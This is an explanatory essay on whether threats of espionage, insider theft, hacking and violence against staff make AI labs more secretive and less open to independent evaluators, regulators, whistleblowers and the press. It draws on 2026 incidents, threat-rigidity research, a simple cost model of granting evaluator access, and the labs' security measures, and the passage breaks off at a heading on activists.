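# Do external threats make AI labs more insular and less accountable?

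## Who threatens AI labs, and who is supposed to watch them?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. They have things other people want, including unreleased models, research their competitors have not worked out, and records of what their users type. Since the spring of 2026, some of their staff have also faced violence. A scattered group of outsiders, from government institutes to newspaper reporters, tries to establish whether the labs' systems are safe and whether the labs describe them truthfully. This scrutiny requires letting some outsiders in, so a lab that guards itself against threats may also shut out the people trying to check its work.

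An external threat is danger from people outside a lab who intend to harm it: spies, thieves, hackers and violent attackers, including any who work through an employee. The definition depends on intent, so it excludes peaceful protesters and researchers who publish embarrassing findings, even if the lab finds them unwelcome.

### Theft for states and rivals

When a lab trains a model, it produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. A government might want the weights for its army and intelligence services, or to save its national companies years of work. A rival firm wants the same head start but often doesn't need the weights to get it, because chip designs, training methods or knowledge of which experiments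 failed can be enough.

The clearest public case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his arrest in March 2024, accusing him of moving the company's AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, which under US law involves benefit to a foreign government. The companies he was helping were private, so state and commercial theft are hard to separate in this case.

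Some governments want information about people more than they want technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. AI labs now hold information at least as sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and politics.

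Outsiders can't easily judge how often states try to steal from AI labs. Constantin (2026) summarised a Financial Times investigation in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The investigation found that hostile governments now target the largest technology companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from the intelligence services in response. Much of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. The public record could understate the danger, because a successful theft would probably stay secret, or overstate it, because companies that want government support have reasons to exaggerate.

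### Insiders

An insider can help an attacker get past a lab's security. Insiders may act for money, out of a grievance, under pressure from a government that can reach their family, or on their own behalf. The case that did the most to draw labs' attention to this threat in 2026 also shows how little first reports can establish.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no camera, so the company installed one. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who was not authorized to use the room, checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly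 accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Officials quickly described the affair as espionage. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linking it to a global race for superintelligence, and the US attorney in San Francisco calling it a matter of national security. But the criminal complaint contains no account of what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings. Prosecutors have instead cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his entire bail, whatever the amount.

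According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, prosecutors also say the Saudi government first paid for the one-way tickets of Alfozan's wife and son, and that a Saudi military officer later rebooked their flights. The defence answers that the officer is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left over a visa problem. On 6 November Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the single count, intercepting oral communications, which carries at most five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

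The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, first held him without bail as a flight risk, but on 24 November released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Prosecutors asked the next day to have the release revoked, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the trial begins on 20 January. There is strong evidence of a hidden recorder, and a suspect has been named, but there is so far no public proof that anyone sent him. The case is therefore a good reason for a lab to adopt restrictions against insiders, but a much weaker reason for restrictions against foreign spies.

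In a filing with the US stock-market regulator before its listing in November 2026, quoted by Constantin, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts. It added that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Companies fill the risk section of such filings with things that might happen, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement that applicants have already used false identities deserves more weight than the rest.

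The filing's phrase doesn't make clear what the applicants wanted. They may have been seeking to spy, to harass, or simply to earn wages. US prosecutors have brought a series of cases over North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under borrowed identities, largely to earn money for the state.

### Hacking

Hackers attack remotely and want a wider range of things: weights and source code, customer data they can sell, passwords to other systems, or a ransom. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later. OpenAI's executives had told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. The decision may have been defensible, but nobody outside the company could question it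 until the Times report.

People who don't want to do damage use the same techniques. In October 2026, researchers at the startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems and then made the intrusion public. The two kinds of intrusion look alike in server activity until someone establishes who is there and why.

### Violence and intimidation

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, a man threw a fire-bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outer gate alight. Guards reportedly put out the flames before firefighters arrived (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*, 2026). Authorities say that less than an hour later the same man reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside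 (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Nobody was hurt at either address. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and reported finding kerosene, a lighter and a document on him that discussed AI's danger to humanity and threatened Altman.

California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry a sentence of 19 years to life. In a separate complaint on 13 April, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) charged him with damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that covers home-made incendiary devices under federal law. He has pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that his public defender called the incident "a property crime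 at best".

By July she was saying that he had been in acute psychosis at the time. Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, reported from court on 8 July that the judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where a California court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. The two explanations, a planned political attack and a young man's illness, may both be true.

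Two days after the firebombing, a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car. Police caught both. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* that it was unclear whether the suspects had targeted Altman himself, though news coverage has tended to link the two incidents. Without a known motive, the shooting is weak evidence of hostility to AI.

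Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian article that relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that a man got into Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 15 April and handed over an envelope addressed to one of its executives. He said that the executive was in danger of being killed and that he wanted to give a warning. The episode ended without force or an arrest. It may have been a threat presented as a warning, or a sincere warning from someone confused. The distinction hardly matters for building security, since a stranger had walked in five days after the attack on OpenAI.

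Il Post also reported that San Francisco police had answered several calls about threats to staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It said some people had applied for jobs at such companies, possibly under false names, and then posted hateful messages and threatened employees. Liferaft, a firm that monitors the web for corporate security departments, found that threats against AI executives and their data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026.

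The police calls make it believable that threats increased, but the sevenfold figure is very weak evidence of how much. Liferaft sells protection against the threats it counts. Il Post did not report what qualified as a threat, how many there were at the start, or whether a message reposted by a hundred people counts once or a hundred times. A sevenfold rise from a handful of threats would call for a different response than one from several thousand. The period also includes the April attacks, which must have set off a lot of angry talk on their own, and the total combines threats against executives with threats against data centres, where the dispute is often about water and electricity.

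### Opposition that breaks no law

Most opposition to AI companies involves no threat to anyone, but this is easy to miss when reports cover threats and peaceful opposition together. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for instance, described the attacks on Altman and then two episodes from the Midwest. In what was at least attempted intimidation, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note against data centres. The other episode was an election in which voters in a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis removed every incumbent on the ballot for the town council after it approved a data-centre project.

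Campaign groups that warn about AI's dangers have drawn the same distinction. The Future of Life Institute, which argues that advanced AI could threaten humanity, condemned the April attack within hours. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. Moderators had flagged one as ambiguous, but none explicitly called for violence. In July demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, as people are entitled to do outside any company.

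The line between threats and journalism can blur too. The attack on Altman's home came days after The New Yorker published a long investigation of him and his company, and the Associated Press mentioned the timing without reporting any connection. In a blog post on the day of the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified, called for good-faith debate, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The request is understandable from someone whose family had been in danger, but it groups speech with fire-bombing. A company that thought about its critics the same way could come to treat an awkward question as a security matter.

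### The people who are supposed to watch

Independent oversight of an AI lab means checks by people the lab does not control. It has five main channels, and each requires something different from the company.

| Channel | Who does it | What it needs from a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluators | Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute; research groups such as METR and Apollo Research | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off; internal documents; staff who answer questions; freedom to publish |
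| Uninvited researchers | Academics, security specialists and hobbyists who test products on sale to the public | An account that stays open; a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules |
| Whistleblowers | Current and former employees | Sight of what happens beyond their own team; contracts that let them speak; no retaliation |
| Regulators | The European Commission's AI Office; US state authorities | Documents, incident reports and access to models, which the law can compel |
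| The press | Reporters and their sources | Staff who are willing to talk; published claims that a reporter can test against what they hear |

Regulators are the only group in the table that can force a lab to cooperate. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and impose fines. Courts can also compel evidence, once someone has brought a case. Invited evaluators have less power, because a lab that finds their visits inconvenient can usually stop inviting them. Whistleblowers have some legal protection. The law forbids retaliation for a "protected disclosure", which is a report of wrongdoing or danger made to a recipient the law names, and newspapers are often not among those recipients.

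The channels also differ in how closely their needs resemble an attacker's aims. An embedded evaluator, a member of an outside body who works inside the lab, needs a badge, a login and access to unreleased models, which is much of what a spy would want. Whistleblowers may carry information out of the building, which is what software for catching thieves is designed to detect. Uninvited researchers mostly need a customer account and some confidence that nobody will sue them. Turnstiles and guards don't affect them, so if a lab restricted their work and cited the April attacks, the attacks would not explain the restriction well.

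### Insularity and accountability

Insularity is how far an organisation keeps outsiders from its premises, systems, staff and information. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to someone independent who can check the explanation and impose consequences. An organisation can be both very insular and very accountable, or neither, although in many organisations one falls as the other rises, and people often treat them as opposites.

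American nuclear power stations are highly insular workplaces, with fences, armed guards, background checks and security plans the public may not read. Yet the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stations its own inspectors at operating plants. Once inspectors have identified themselves and complied with the site's security and radiation controls, federal rules give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, so they can enter the control room. The Commission can also fine the operator or order a shutdown.

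OceanGate, the company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, was the opposite in many respects. It published an essay explaining why it had not sought certification for its submersible, the Titan, from the independent societies that classify ships. Its waiver told passengers that no regulatory body had approved the vessel, and it brought a television crew on an expedition in 2022. Its openness had limits, since it had dismissed and later sued a senior employee who raised safety concerns. What it did disclose gave no outsider the power to stop the dives, and no authority stopped them before the Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

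So the number of locked doors at an AI lab measures only its insularity. A company could put every floor behind a turnstile and still give government evaluators a pass and the right to publish their findings. It could also hold open days and let anyone download its model weights, even though nobody could find out how it had tested the model or penalise it for testing badly.

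## Why would a threatened organisation shut outsiders out?

The claim that danger tends to cut an organisation off from the people who check it comes mostly from management research on "threat rigidity". In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that people, groups and organisations respond in much the same way when something threatens their vital interests. They take in less information, because they narrow their attention and rely on fewer channels, and they tighten control, so that fewer people, higher up, make the decisions. Both changes push them towards the responses they have practised most. An organisation in danger can still stay open to the people who check it, as when a nuclear plant has both fences and resident inspectors.

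### How fear could close a lab

After an attack on an AI lab, executives might spend more time with the security team and less on reports from anyone else. Decisions that a research manager used to make, such as whether an outside evaluator may see an unreleased model, might move up to a few people who have never met the evaluator. They might then restrict access because that is what the company already knows how to do. This could happen without anyone wanting to escape scrutiny. But the thesis is about information and authority inside organisations, so applying it to the treatment of inspectors requires a further inference.

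Staw and colleagues predicted that members of a threatened group would back their leaders, press for agreement and play down dissent if they blamed an outside source and expected to beat the threat. If they instead blamed their own organisation's failings, or expected to lose, cohesion would fall, dissent would appear and control would loosen.

A fire-bomb at the chief executive's house plainly comes from outside, so it should make a company close ranks. It is less clear who is to blame for a recorder in a conference room. Management can attribute it to a foreign power or to failures in its own hiring and room security. Staff who believe a foreign power was responsible will probably be slower to ask awkward questions.

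Staw and colleagues argued that rigidity may well be the right response when conditions change slowly, but can make the danger worse when they change radically. They built the argument from earlier studies rather than new data, and called their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Most of their evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

### What the experiments found

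In an early test of the thesis in 1985, Gladstein and Reilly had groups of business students run companies in a simulation called the Tycoon game. Under threat, the groups used less information to make decisions, as the thesis predicts, but contrary to the thesis, control did not become more centralised.

Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, reported much stronger support. He asked 26 three-person teams of civilians to plan an evacuation from hostile territory. In each team, one member led, one handled intelligence and one handled logistics. Thirteen teams believed they would be working short of oxygen in a climate chamber that could simulate altitudes of up to 6,000 metres. A physician told them they might vomit, faint or have heart palpitations, but the oxygen level never dropped.

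Leaders in the threatened teams exerted more control, and members deliberated less in their e-mails. Both differences were a little over one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. The threatened teams also opened fewer of the messages that held relevant information and made many more errors in their plans, the latter a difference of about two standard deviations. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 13 teams in each group. Three of the weaker results, including the one on opened messages, reach statistical significance only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

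The strongest evidence against the thesis comes from an experiment on US Navy students. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, recruited 78 students at a naval technical school and told some of them that tear gas would enter the room during the task, though it never did. Each student looked at 25 pairs of patterns and chose the one with more white in it, saw what his partner had chosen, and then gave a final answer. The partner was an actor on videotape, playing either a lieutenant, who outranked the student, or a seaman, whom the student outranked. The patterns had no right answer, and the experimenters staged most of the disagreements.

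The higher-ranking students listened more to the seaman when they expected gas, which is the opposite of what should have happened if threat centralises authority. They stuck to their own choice in 73% of disagreements without the threat and 60% with it. Students paired with the lieutenant also became more deferential, sticking to their own choice 57% of the time without the threat and 41% with it. However, the experimenters also told students in the threatened groups that only their own final score would count for the team, and that extra responsibility could have made them less sure of themselves.

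Kamphuis offered a reason to discount results like these. He classed choosing the whiter of two patterns as a simple task that involves no real teamwork, and he noted that work done by fixed rules does not suffer under threat. A lab's decision about whether to admit an evaluator is closer to his evacuation exercise, because it depends on combining what several people know. But some contrary evidence remains. Driskell and Salas cited a 1955 study of four-person groups in which stress led members to ask for each other's opinions more often. Even if stress makes an executive listen more to colleagues, the executive may still turn outsiders away.

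Threat can also make people decide badly without making them rigid. In a doctoral thesis, Laycock found that individuals under threat performed worse, chased short-term rewards and were less likely to persist with one choice. A lab that reacted this way might announce a visitor ban one week and a transparency programme the next.

Kamphuis described one case that comes close to shutting out outsiders. During an ambush in Iraq, the commanders of a military company mistook a large attack for a small one, ordered their reaction force to drive straight into it, and turned down help from their battalion. He attributed the refusal to a drive to stay in control. He chose the case to illustrate the thesis, so it can't count as a test of it.

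His second experiment, with 58 teams of Dutch officer cadets, is more encouraging. Some teams were first trained in who on the team knew what and how to combine that knowledge. Threat damaged coordination only in the untrained teams. If the finding applies to AI labs, a lab that has rehearsed how evaluators would keep working during a security emergency should be less likely to drop them when one comes.

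Evidence from working organisations is harder to apply, partly because researchers have used the word "threat" so broadly. Amabile and Conti (1999) used it for any external event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests, and applied the theory to a company that was cutting its workforce. Job cuts and arson both fit that definition, but there is no good reason to assume that managers react to them in the same way. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of this research and found that scholars had often strayed from the theory's core arguments. They called for research into which threats produce rigid responses, and in what circumstances.

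So we can reasonably expect a threatened AI lab to use less information and, with somewhat less confidence, to centralise control. It is plausible that it will also exclude independent evaluators, but these experiments did not test that.

### Secrecy without fear

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that officials keep what they know to themselves, even when they aren't afraid, because knowing more gives them power over the politicians they serve. He accepted that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, and that private firms need it against competitors. But he complained that officials extend secrecy much further because it protects them from criticism. He wrote that "nothing is so fanatically defended by the bureaucracy" as the official secret (*Weber*, 2009, translated by Harper's magazine).

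Weber wrote mainly about the state, but he thought secrets were safer in a businessman's books than in government files. He also observed that the people in charge of any organisation gain power when it takes a fighting stance towards the outside world. On his account, an attack on an AI lab gives managers an occasion to impose restrictions they already had reasons to want.

He supported this claim with examples but did not test it. Prussian church authorities, for instance, threatened to discipline pastors who let outsiders learn of the reprimands they had received. In 1997 a US commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan made a related point, describing government secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot see.

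### A model of the decision to grant access

A lab that is neither panicking nor hiding anything may still refuse access the public would want it to grant. The following model, which uses invented numbers, shows why.

Suppose an outside evaluator asks to examine an unreleased model. Granting access would bring the lab a benefit *b*, because the evaluator may find flaws and a good report would make the lab more credible. Access would also carry a probability *p* of a leak, which would do the lab harm *L*. If the lab considers only itself, it grants access when *b* is greater than *pL*.

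Other people also gain from the visit, by *s*, because they learn whether the model is dangerous, but they lose *E* if it leaks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives reasons to think that both are large: thieves could use a powerful model to harm people unconnected to the lab, and people exposed to such risks deserve to have independent experts examine the lab's precautions. Society as a whole, including the lab, gains from the visit when *b + s* exceeds *p(L + E)*.

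Let *b* be 2, *s* be 10, and *L* and *E* be 100 each.

| Chance of a leak | Lab's expected loss | Lab's choice (benefit 2) | Society's expected loss | Best choice for society (benefit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Grant | 2 | Grant |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | Grant | 3 | Grant |
| 3% | 3 | Refuse | 6 | Grant |
| 7% | 7 | Refuse | 14 | Refuse |

When the chance of a leak is 1%, the lab lets the evaluator in. If spies take an interest in the company and the chance rises to 3%, the lab refuses, although access would still leave society better off by 6. If a safeguard, such as having the evaluator work only on the lab's own machines, lowers the chance to 1.5%, the lab grants access again. At 7%, refusing is better for both the lab and society. Refusing is better for the lab but worse for society whenever the chance of a leak is between 2% (*b*/*L*) and 6% ((*b* + *s*)/(*L* + *E*)).

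Openness is not always the better choice in this model. If a leak would do the public 500 units of harm instead of 100, both limits are 2%. If it would do 1,000, society's limit drops to about 1.1%, and a lab facing a 1.5% risk would admit an evaluator it should keep out. METR, which evaluates AI models and so has an interest in access, also accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security.

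The weak point in practice is *p*. Nobody can measure it well, and the lab itself estimates it using security information that outsiders can't see, so a lab that wanted to refuse could simply say the risk was 7%.

The benefit *b* can also be negative, for example if the evaluator might find something that would lose the lab a large contract. Such a lab would refuse even if a safeguard removed all risk of a leak. One could therefore test a lab's reasons by offering it a safeguard against the leak it says it fears and seeing whether it lets the evaluator in.

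### When threats open doors

A threat can also make outsiders more useful. A company depends on outsiders for money, staff, electricity and permission to operate, and when those are at risk it has more reason to show that it deserves them. In the model, this raises *b*. If an independent endorsement became worth 4 to the lab instead of 2, the lab would grant access even with a 3% chance of a leak.

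George (2006) considered how decision makers respond to pressures on their organisation's legitimacy, its acceptance as proper and rightful. The analysis combines threat rigidity with prospect theory, which holds that people facing a loss will take gambles they would otherwise refuse. Letting in a critic is such a gamble. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, separated the aspects of a threat relevant to threat rigidity from those relevant to prospect theory, and found that threats had the effects earlier researchers had predicted. So the kind of threat probably matters. A lab that fears for its secrets has reason to shut outsiders out, but one that fears for its reputation may do better to let them in.

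A threatened company may become less insular without becoming more accountable if it brings in outsiders who don't hold it to account, such as the police, former intelligence officers and sympathetic experts. An outside evaluator with no right to publish makes the company more credible but gives the public little information it can use.

### Other reasons for secrecy

AI companies were secretive before anyone attacked their staff. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train models. The paper lists objections people have raised to transparency, including trade secrets, innovation, privacy, national security and public safety, only some of which involve attackers.

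Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation. Competitors benefit as much from reading about a training method in a published paper as from stealing it. The law also encourages secrecy, because US courts protect a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both the competitive landscape and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered.

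Legal liability gives companies a reason to avoid written warnings. If an evaluator reports a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the report may later help someone suing the company. Details of the training data can also help copyright holders who want payment. These worries make *b* smaller, and they would exist even without the threat of spying or arson.

A coming share sale gives a company reasons both to withhold information and to disclose it. US securities law limits what a company may say in public while it prepares to sell shares, so one that goes quiet in the months before a listing may be following its lawyers' advice. A bad test result shortly before the sale could also lower the share price. But the same law requires the company to tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic disclosed for this reason that people had sought jobs there under false identities.

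Government demands for secrecy are the hardest for outsiders to detect. An agency that buys or tests a model may insist on secrecy and may forbid the lab to disclose the demand. If the agency is worried about foreign spies, the restriction is still a response to an external threat, though the lab didn't choose it.

### Four checks on a restriction

Different motives can lead a lab to impose the same restriction, so the lab's own explanation isn't enough to show whether an external threat caused it. Four checks can help: the restriction's timing, its fit with the threat, its exemptions and its reversal.

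A threat can only have caused a restriction that came after it. That order is only weak evidence of cause, though, because threats are now so frequent that almost any new rule will follow one. Dated plans are better evidence of when a lab decided on a restriction than dated announcements are. Labs that nobody attacked are also a useful comparison. If they imposed the same restriction in the same month, competition or a new law may be the likelier cause, although fear can spread from one company to another.

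A restriction fits a threat if it blocks the route the attack took. If someone hides a recorder in a conference room, the lab has good reason to search rooms and ban visitors' devices, but the incident doesn't explain a new rule that stops evaluators from publishing their findings.

Computer security offers a standard for judging secrecy. As Hall and colleagues recount, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They concede that hiding the design can slow an attacker down, but say that a defender who relies on this gains a false sense of security and loses the help of people who would have reported flaws. Secrecy about model weights closely fits the threat of theft, because a thief need only copy them, but secrecy about how a lab tests its models usually fits that threat less well. A poor fit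 doesn't prove bad faith, because if threat rigidity is right, frightened managers reach for familiar measures whether or not these suit the danger.

Exemptions are often more revealing, because they can show whether a lab is acting out of fear or a dislike of criticism. A lab worried about leaks should decide whom to admit by the risk they pose. If investors and friendly writers can still visit but critics who have passed the same background checks can't, the lab is probably choosing people by their opinions. Unequal treatment can also have an innocent explanation. For example, a government evaluator may have a security clearance that an academic lacks.

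To check for reversal, outsiders can see whether the lab lifts the restriction when the threat falls. If fear led to the restriction, the lab should relax it as the fear eases, whereas Weber's account suggests that officials would keep it. This is the slowest check to apply. A lab can withdraw extra guards after a court has dealt with an arsonist, but spy agencies don't announce when they stop trying to steal models, and the threat of theft may not fall while the models remain valuable. In the meantime, outsiders can check whether the lab set a date for reviewing the restriction and whether anyone carried out the review.

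## What have AI labs closed or guarded since the threats grew?

The argument for locking down AI labs predates the violence against their staff. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring over an alleged leak, published an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter "Lock Down the Labs", he argued that the leading American labs guarded their work about as well as an ordinary software startup, and that the Chinese government would soon obtain that work.

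Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the discoveries about training that let a company build a better model with the same computers. He considered the secrets more urgent because weights stolen in 2024 would soon be out of date, while a training method would help with later models too. Thousands of people at the labs had access to the secrets with almost no background checks, he wrote, though probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. Labs could vet those few, separate them from their colleagues and watch them closely. Trading firms already do this, he pointed out, to protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

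Stopping a determined government would take much more. Aschenbrenner's list included data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, approval by several people before any code runs, and limits on employees' freedom to leave. He thought labs would need the government's help, partly because only the state can threaten leakers with prison. The only outsiders on the list were hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body, who would test the defences.

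Aschenbrenner answered the objection that these security measures would slow research. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose to its competitors, he argued, but a country whose labs all accept it still keeps 90% of its progress as an advantage, compared with none if thieves take everything at once. The slowdown would be harder to justify if thieves got only part of the work or got it late. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

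### RAND's five levels

Less than a week before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a more technical report on securing model weights. It defined five security levels, which labs and their critics now use as a common scale.

| Level | Attackers a lab at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
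| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's early recommendations were fairly modest. It advised labs to keep model weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access them, set up programmes against insider threats, and pay outside specialists to attack their defences. Little of this makes it harder to check whether a model is safe. An evaluator can question a model without having its weights, and can use the lab's own machines for tests that need deeper access.

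The labs have adopted some of these security measures. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that by 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2", the second of RAND's five security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than a hundred security controls for its most capable models. Two people must approve access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data slows the copying of such a large file, which gives the company time to notice.

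These efforts still fall well short of what Aschenbrenner wanted. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report relied on two unnamed people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), but Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, gave the same assessment under her own name (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers.

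Rosen said that going further would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, and that this could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the newspaper that the labs should be required to do more. Neither woman has an obvious interest in hiding how a lab tests its models, so their criticism is a good reason to think that stricter protection of weights addresses a real danger, even if a company might also gain from it in other ways.

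### Compartments and guarded rooms

OpenAI's best-documented tightening of security came in 2025. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had begun to keep some of its most valuable technology on computers with no connection to other networks, control access to some rooms with fingerprint scanners, and block its systems from reaching the internet without approval. It had also restricted sensitive projects to named people who needed access, a practice OpenAI calls "tenting". While the company was developing the reasoning model o1, staff were supposed to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

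According to that report, OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. But distillation needs only a customer's access to the product, so fingerprint scanners and compartments would not have prevented it. DeepSeek's success may instead have persuaded executives that Chinese companies could now make good use of anything they stole. It also gave OpenAI a strong new competitor, which is a reason for secrecy even without theft.

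Constantin's summary of a later Financial Times investigation, from November 2026, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI's offices, with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas under different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Fear of espionage is only one possible reason for Meta's locked building. Meta assembled the lab in 2025 largely by offering its rivals' researchers very high pay, and it has good reason to expect the rivals to try the same. Keeping most Meta employees out of the lab limits what a departing employee can take to a competitor, and it may also protect a highly paid team from interruptions.

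### Watching the staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited former American security officials. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the NSA, to its board in 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Constantin's summary also mentions recruits from the CIA. In 2025 Anthropic created a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The company has also hired from the intelligence services for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. It told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them for insider risk.

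Anthropic recruited for 9 posts related to insider threats in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by late November 2026, according to figures from the recruitment company Revelio Labs. OpenAI went from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. The figures appear in 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, which doesn't compare them with the companies' total hiring. Both companies were growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. The recorder that OpenAI found in its conference room on 30 September can account for at most the last two months of recruitment.

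OpenAI's job advertisements are more informative than the totals. In early 2024, it wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. By late 2026, it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, and offered a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The senior investigator would look for threats before they caused harm, using computer logs, door records, public sources, interviews, and software that detects sensitive data leaving the company or employees behaving unusually.

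The people who run such software decide whether they are looking at a thief or a whistleblower, and training and experience lead investigators from intelligence or law enforcement to look for thieves. A company therefore needs a clear rule about what they must not investigate, even if they aren't hostile to whistleblowers.

Some OpenAI employees wanted more security long before they got it. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns internally even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). After the bugging case, researchers again called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). The early warnings would have given OpenAI's managers an excuse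 to close the company off years earlier, had they wanted one.

### The dispute over activists

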